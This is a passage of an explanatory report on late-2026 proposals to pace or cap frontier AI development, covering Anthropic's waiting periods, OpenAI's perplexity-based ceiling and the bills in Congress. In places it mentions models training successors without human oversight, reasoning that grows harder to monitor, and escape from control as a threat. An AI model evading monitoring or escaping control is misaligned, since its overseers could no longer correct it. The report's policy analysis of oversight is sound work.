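Some of the evidence for self-improvement comes from Anthropic. Michael Sellitto, who heads its policy work in Asia and the Pacific, told a conference on 3 December that Claude had led almost none of the work of building a new model at the start of the year, 3 per cent by March and 26 per cent by August. Rediff reports that he thought models might train their successors without human oversight as early as 2027 if nobody intervened. Three figures over eight months are weak support for that forecast. But METR, a testing organisation that had agreed in October to assess Anthropic's models and safety practices, reported in November that the company's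 models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help (The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*).

### Anthropic's five principles

Amodei's second essay, published on 30 November, outlines a law for companies that build models at or near the frontier. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) summarises its five principles:

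- Companies would assess a frontier model's risks before they start training it and before they use it internally, as well as before release. They would also disclose serious incidents.
- A government body, or outsiders it had approved, would test and audit the models. The authorities could block a model's training, internal use or release if it posed an unacceptable risk.
- Independent evaluators would work inside each company with access close to an employee's.
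- A company would wait about 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next generation. An agency could extend the wait.
- A model that reached a given level of capability would have to meet matching standards of safety and security, and the authorities could stop its training or deployment if it did not.

Risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators are procedural requirements. The waiting period limits the pace of development. The last principle relies on capability thresholds, but the essay leaves their levels for others to set.

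Most earlier American rules dealt with the release of models. Sellitto explained that a company's internal models can be weeks or even a couple of months ahead of what the public knows about, and may be the most dangerous because they are the most capable. On the day the essay was published, Anthropic disclosed that unreleased Claude models had found a new way to attack the mathematics behind new encryption standards. The attack would need impractical amounts of computing power, but cryptographers were worried enough to form an emergency review group. A rule that applied only at release would not have prevented the discovery.

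### How a waiting period changes the pace

A developer that takes 182 days to build each new model, using the latest one to help build the next, would produce about 2.0 generations a year. If it had to wait 75 days each time, the middle of Amodei's range, and did nothing useful while waiting, each cycle would take 257 days and it would produce about 1.4 generations a year.

The wait has a much larger effect if AI shortens the building time, as the table shows.

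| Days to build a model | Generations a year, no wait | With a 14-day wait | With a 75-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| **182** | 2.0 | 1.9 | 1.4 |
| **91** | 4.0 | 3.5 | 2.2 |
| **30** | 12.2 | 8.3 | 3.5 |

With a 75-day wait, even a developer that could build a model instantly could produce only about 4.9 generations a year (365 ÷ 75). With a 14-day wait, it could produce 26. Amodei's term "speed limit" therefore fits the 75-day wait, which would do relatively little today but would prevent a sudden burst of many generations. The wait would not limit how much more capable each generation is than the last.

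These figures assume that work stops during the wait, but the proposal bars only the new model from helping, so engineers could continue with an older one. If the new model would have let them work 1.25 times as fast, 75 days with the old model achieve as much as 60 days with the new one. The wait then delays them by 15 days, and they still produce about 1.9 generations a year. If the new model would have made them five times as fast, the same wait delays them by 60 days. The delay is therefore short when AI is only a modest help and long when AI does most of the work, which is when Amodei most wants people to have time to examine the new model.

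Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety non-profit, called the proposed waits "too fast". Common Dreams (2026) quotes him as saying that nothing Amodei proposes would stop progress from accelerating dramatically from today's pace. The table partly supports him. A developer that cut its building time from 182 days to 30 could go from 2.0 generations a year to 3.5 while obeying a 75-day wait, though without the rule it could reach 12.2. His objection also leaves out the other principles, which would let the authorities stop a model altogether.

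### The voluntary 14 days

Anthropic is trying a shorter wait on its own models. For 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research meant to make future models more capable. Research on safety and security is exempt once the company has confirmed that the model is safe to use internally. If no other work overlapped with the wait, a developer with a 182-day cycle would progress about 7 per cent more slowly.

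Anthropic also delayed the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. The company continued small-scale research and said it would delay further if its safety work was not ready. It had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work and planned to move more than a hundred others. It also said it had fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay.

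Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or can see when training begins. The company also decides which research counts as safety work and when its safeguards are good enough. The post concedes that some delay probably happened, because Anthropic had mentioned a delay of more than a month in the prospectus for its stock-market listing, where a false statement could get it into legal trouble. Anthropic's shares rose on the day the essay came out, but index funds also had to buy them that day.

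Sellitto acknowledged that there would need to be some way to verify a waiting period. An inspector would have to know which model did which work, and whether the aim was to make the next model more capable or safer. Better monitoring of AI agents, for instance, could do both. Anthropic has started to require that its most sensitive models run only on computers with tightly restricted access, which should make their use easier to trace. It is also working with METR and the consulting firm Accenture to place auditors inside the company, much as bank supervisors work inside banks.

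Those auditors may not see everything. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz says the companies have let evaluators in but have not given them the promised employee-like access, partly to protect trade secrets. An inspector's ability to catch a company breaking a compulsory wait would depend on the same access.

### OpenAI's movable ceiling

Altman and Greg Brockman published OpenAI's proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, on the same day. They call for limits on how far superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond human intelligence, can surpass people's intelligence. They argue that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system if it were far beyond their understanding. The limits could rise as safety methods improve and people's own capabilities grow.

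A developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each capability threshold. OpenAI thinks the test for the first threshold should be monitorability, because models have become harder to monitor as they have grown more capable. The researchers who raised the concern about readable reasoning in 2025 did not make it a condition for further development, as this proposal would.

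Amodei's waiting period and OpenAI's ceiling would restrict different companies at different times. Under the waiting period, a developer could always build another model once enough days had passed. The ceiling would require a developer that cannot monitor its models to stop at the threshold, however slowly it got there.

OpenAI also complained that it was making safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals followed comparable standards. In September it had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, which it said put it at a real competitive disadvantage. Like the frightened firm in the two-developer example, it needed evidence about its rivals. In November it began to supply such evidence about itself by publishing perplexity, a commercially sensitive measure of its progress.

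In NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), Altman calls the ceiling a high-level idea whose details will matter a lot. He thinks society will soon have to decide how much smarter than people it is comfortable letting AI become. OpenAI has not said who would make that decision or enforce it.

### What perplexity measures

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each point it assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Perplexity measures how well it predicted the tokens that actually came. If the model gave them probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, up to the last of N tokens, then

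log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) ÷ N

perplexity = e^(log-perplexity)

Suppose a model gave the three tokens of a text probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.5. The natural logarithms of these probabilities are about −0.69, −1.39 and −0.69. The log-perplexity is the negative of their average, 2.77 ÷ 3 = 0.92, and the perplexity is about 2.5. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.5 equally likely tokens. Lower scores are better, and a perfect predictor would have a log-perplexity of zero.

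Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, gives the company's figures in its *Perplexity and Intelligence*. The table's last column converts them into the typical probability the model assigned to the correct token, assuming he used natural logarithms.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| **GPT-3.5** | 0.99 | 37% |
| **GPT-4** | 0.91 | 40% |
| **Model that began solving open problems in mathematics** | 0.76 | 47% |
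| **Range in which Pachocki expects new capabilities** | 0.68–0.70 | about 50% |

The improvements look small, but Pachocki argues that important new abilities appeared alongside them. He also thinks the measure will last longer than ordinary tests, which become less useful as models improve. GPT-2 would have failed most of today's tests, and GPT-4 had nearly mastered the older ones.

Pachocki expects AI to contribute more to research on pretraining. OpenAI had posed open mathematical problems to its models for more than a year before one suddenly began to produce groundbreaking results. He thinks a similar jump could happen in pretraining as soon as 2027, too fast for research on monitoring to keep up. He therefore wants developers to agree on a first limit and on what they must achieve before crossing it, such as finding a replacement for monitoring models' written reasoning.

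### Whether perplexity can carry a legal threshold

Perplexity reflects progress that California's count of training operations misses, because developers keep finding ways to train a better model with the same amount of computing. Tenobrus, a METR employee writing in a personal capacity, called perplexity a much better guide than computing alone, though not necessarily the right measure for setting a pace. A developer can also measure perplexity as soon as pretraining ends, before anyone has used the model.

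However, companies' scores are not directly comparable, an objection Microsoft's AI chief raises in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. Developers divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models assign the same probability to a 1,000-character passage, giving each a total loss (the sum of the negative logarithms of the token probabilities) of 200. One model divides the passage into 250 tokens and scores 0.80, while the other divides it into 200 and scores 1.00. A law that stopped development once a score fell to 0.90 would stop the first company but not the second, although their models predict equally well. Regulators could fix this by dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead of tokens, which gives both models 0.20.

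They would have more trouble agreeing on the text to test on. OpenAI's figures come from its internal code, which its rivals don't have and which its own models may predict unusually well. A legal test would need text that no developer had used for training, and somebody would have to keep it secret and replace it regularly. Developers might also leave some kinds of text out of training so that their models scored worse on the official test without becoming much less useful.

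The most serious weakness is that perplexity covers only pretraining. Pachocki admits that written reasoning greatly increases what a model can do without improving its score. thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 scored almost the same, though OpenAI released them nearly three years apart. A ceiling set just beyond GPT-4's score would therefore have allowed almost all the progress OpenAI made between the two releases.

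A particular score does not correspond to a particular danger either. Pachocki says nobody could have known in advance which abilities would appear at which score, and he does not know what the next range of scores will bring. He also does not know the lowest score that any model could reach. As models approach it, smaller improvements in the score will represent larger gains in ability, so evenly spaced limits would not be equally cautious. The scale also has no point that corresponds to human intelligence, and OpenAI's first principle requires one.

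Perplexity could trigger closer testing, since a large improvement is a good reason to look for new abilities, but it would be a poor legal limit on its own. OpenAI proposes using it alongside other evaluations. Pachocki did not name a first limit or a date.

### The bills and drafts in Congress

Three senators were already negotiating a bill when Amodei's first essay appeared: John Thune, the Republican majority leader; Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee; and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat who had also sponsored the DNA-screening bill. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), citing Reuters, describes a duty of care that would require developers to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. This duty concerns design, but it leaves the choice of safeguards to the developer, as did the "reasonable care" requirement in California's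 vetoed SB 1047. By mid-September the negotiators had not published a text and were still arguing over who would run the safety tests.

Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would also pause advanced AI development until comprehensive federal rules are in place.

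Anthropic circulated its own draft bill to congressional offices, and the press obtained it in October. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* describes its terms. Independent evaluators from a federal register would examine AI companies. The companies could pay the evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the results. An evaluator who found an imminent threat would have 72 hours to inform the Commerce Department.

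The table compares these texts with the two outlines that Anthropic published in June and November.

| Proposal | When a model could be stopped | Who could stop it |
|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic's framework (June)** | It poses an unacceptable risk | A government agency |
| **Senate talks (September)** | It is one of the most capable models and the government judges it unsafe | The government, subject to challenge in a federal court |
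| **Sanders and Casar (September)** | It surpasses human intellectual abilities | Congress, through a permanent ban |
| **FRONTIER Act** | It is dangerous | The government |
| **Anthropic's draft bill (October)** | It creates an imminent threat of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or severe injury to more than 50 people, through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or escape from control | A federal judge in Washington, at the Commerce Department's request |
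| **Amodei's principles (November)** | It poses an unacceptable risk, or its safeguards fall short of the standard for its capability | A government authority |

The proposals also differ on pre-emption. The Senate draft would override state AI laws, which could include those in California, New York and Illinois. Anthropic's October draft would override some state laws on disclosing risks, outside evaluation and reporting incidents. In November Amodei wrote that a federal law should mainly set minimum requirements, leaving states free to go further in most areas. He also wanted companies to remain liable for harm caused by their carelessness, even if they had complied with the new law.

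Some lawmakers want certain companies to keep a "kill switch" to stop their systems after a breach, according to the Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026). Like the shutdown rule in SB 1047, the proposal would not require Congress to decide how capable a model may become.

### Anthropic's essays and its draft bill

Anthropic's position changed considerably between June and November. In June, Amodei argued in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that political institutions were moving too slowly for the technology. The framework published with that essay was modeled on aviation, where regulators inspect aircraft before they fly. It would let a government agency block or withdraw dangerous AI models. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that the framework would apply to companies that trained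 a model with more than 10²⁵ operations and had either AI revenue above $500 million or annual AI research spending above $1 billion.

The October draft moved the decision from the agency to a judge and required the threat to be imminent. A model that could help somebody make a biological weapon might not meet that standard until somebody was about to use it. Anthropic had won a similar restriction in SB 1047, but it applied only to penalties.

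The draft barred every other department and official from suspending a model's development, deployment or internal use. The provision could have removed a power the government had just used. Anthropic had halted access to two of its models on 12 June because of US export controls, and restored it on 1 July after the government lifted the restrictions.

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal lobbying, defended the draft in a statement reproduced in thezvi's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. He said Anthropic had shared the draft with a few offices that wanted to see its ideas in legislative language, and that the proposals on pacing were too new to include. He also said the company had to address the concerns of some members of Congress who would not support a law that did nothing to limit state or federal regulation. He promised to revise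 the language on pre-emption and make clearer that states could regulate a company's ability to shut down a model.

The need for votes is a fair explanation for some pre-emption, but a weaker one for an opening offer that already contained so many concessions. The sponsors of the 1994 wiretap law narrowed their bill in negotiations with companies, whereas in this case a company had written the narrow version itself.

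Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, praised Amodei's November essay but said Anthropic had supported only one federal bill, which did none of what the essay recommended. He concluded that the company wants to race towards self-improving AI with as little oversight as possible. The lobbying record justifies his distrust, but it doesn't prove that motive, because a company may ask for less than it wants in order to get something passed. Bullock suggested a better test: writing the strong bill the essay describes and seeing whether Anthropic supports it. Amodei has said passing his five principles will be one of his top priorities.

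### Regulatory capture and competition with China

President Trump, who regards AI as critical to global competition and the stock market, has resisted anything that might hold the industry back. David Sacks, now co-chair of the president's council on science and technology, called Amodei's plan regulatory capture. He argued that large developers can absorb the fixed costs of audits and evaluators, especially when they sell a single family of models. But he said the rules would not work for the many small custom models that businesses use.

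Fixed costs favour large firms, and the companies proposing these rules would be among the few that could easily afford them. But Amodei's outline covers only companies at or near the frontier, so most custom models should fall outside it. The waiting period would also restrict the leaders most, because it applies to models much more capable than earlier ones, and a rival that was catching up would benefit. Sacks's objection is stronger against the embedded evaluators and repeated audits, which a new company would need as soon as it came close to the frontier. Leaving small models out is also risky, since people can download some of them and remove their safeguards.

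Amodei shares part of the administration's concern about China. He considers a complete pause "infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. He argues that the United States has enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions, and he supports three bills that Mowshowitz describes as ways to slow or restrain China.

A longer wait would erode that lead more. Suppose American developers are 182 days ahead, both sides take 182 days to build a model, and only the Americans wait between generations. If each wait lasted 75 days and overlapped with no other work, the Americans would lose their lead in about 20 months. With a 14-day wait, the lead would last about seven years. Chinese developers who relied on copying American advances would catch up more slowly. So the objection about China is weak against what Anthropic is doing now. It is stronger against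 the law that Amodei wants, unless China adopts a similar limit or export controls slow its developers.

### Critics who want stricter limits

Other critics doubt that regulators can judge models one at a time. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield, researchers at the AI Futures Project, argue that scientists don't know how to reliably predict what dangers a model may pose, so companies could continue dangerous work with official approval. Mowshowitz supports most of Amodei's principles but worries that a company could satisfy the rule on risk assessments with a report written to please the regulator. He says Anthropic has already prepared one safety framework for California's law and kept another that it treats as the real one.

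Their criticism also applies to OpenAI's plan, because somebody must decide whether a developer has shown that it can monitor its model. It is a weaker objection to a waiting period, which takes effect whether or not anyone has found a danger. That is a good reason to combine a fixed wait with testing rather than rely on testing alone.

Some employees of the companies also want to go further. VandeHei and Allen cite reporting that many people at OpenAI and Anthropic believe their companies can no longer safely release their most powerful internal models, and that some want to stop training new ones. Amodei confirmed that Anthropic had recently delayed its releases.

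Sanders and Casar think slowing down is not enough. Casar wants to ban AI that is "too powerful for humans to control". Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, compares the companies' pursuit of superintelligence to Russian roulette. The group Irreplaceable has begun a campaign, modelled on the nuclear freeze movement of the 1980s, to halt all frontier AI development. Its director, Phil Aroneanu, says a pause would give Congress time to write good laws.

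AI systems already surpass people at some intellectual tasks and fail at others, so regulators enforcing a permanent ban would have to decide which abilities count and how to measure them, ideally before a developer passed the limit. OpenAI faces the same problem. A ban would still remove the need to decide case by case which safeguards are good enough, and a pause would be simpler to state than a ceiling. Amodei disagrees with supporters of a ban mainly because he thinks careful companies can build such systems safely, though he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Mowshowitz objects that Amodei does not explain why he believes it can be done safely or how he would find out that he was wrong.

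### Voters, the next Congress and a global pact

An AP-NORC poll in September found that 64 per cent of Americans thought AI had been developing "too fast". This is good evidence of unease about the pace, but respondents did not choose between a 75-day wait, a ceiling and a permanent ban, or say what they would give up to slow development. As with SB 1047, support for any one bill could depend heavily on the wording of the question.

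Democrats won back Congress in the November midterm elections and will take control in January 2027. They have promised to give safeguards more attention than the Republican majority did, and some Republicans have joined them in proposing to slow AI development. But Trump can veto a bill, and Congress needs two thirds of each house to override him. Members also have not agreed on which measures a bill should include, whether it should override state laws, or whether to create a new Senate committee for AI.

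Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology suggested that Democrats look for common ground with the legislative framework the White House published in March, which dealt with subjects such as protecting children, electricity costs and intellectual property. Working from it might produce a law Trump would sign, but those subjects have little to do with self-improving AI, so negotiators would still have to add any limit on pace or capability. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which supports compulsory audits, was more hopeful about federal rules than she had been a year earlier. She thought public interest and the growing number of state laws were putting pressure on Congress.

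The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, has called for a global pact based on the principle that humans must always control AI. Hassabis endorsed the idea on 30 November and said he looked forward to working with governments on it. Many governments could probably accept that principle, because it doesn't specify what developers must or must not do. To restrain a race between countries, they would also have to agree on a limit that inspectors could check, and let foreign inspectors into the companies they most want to protect.
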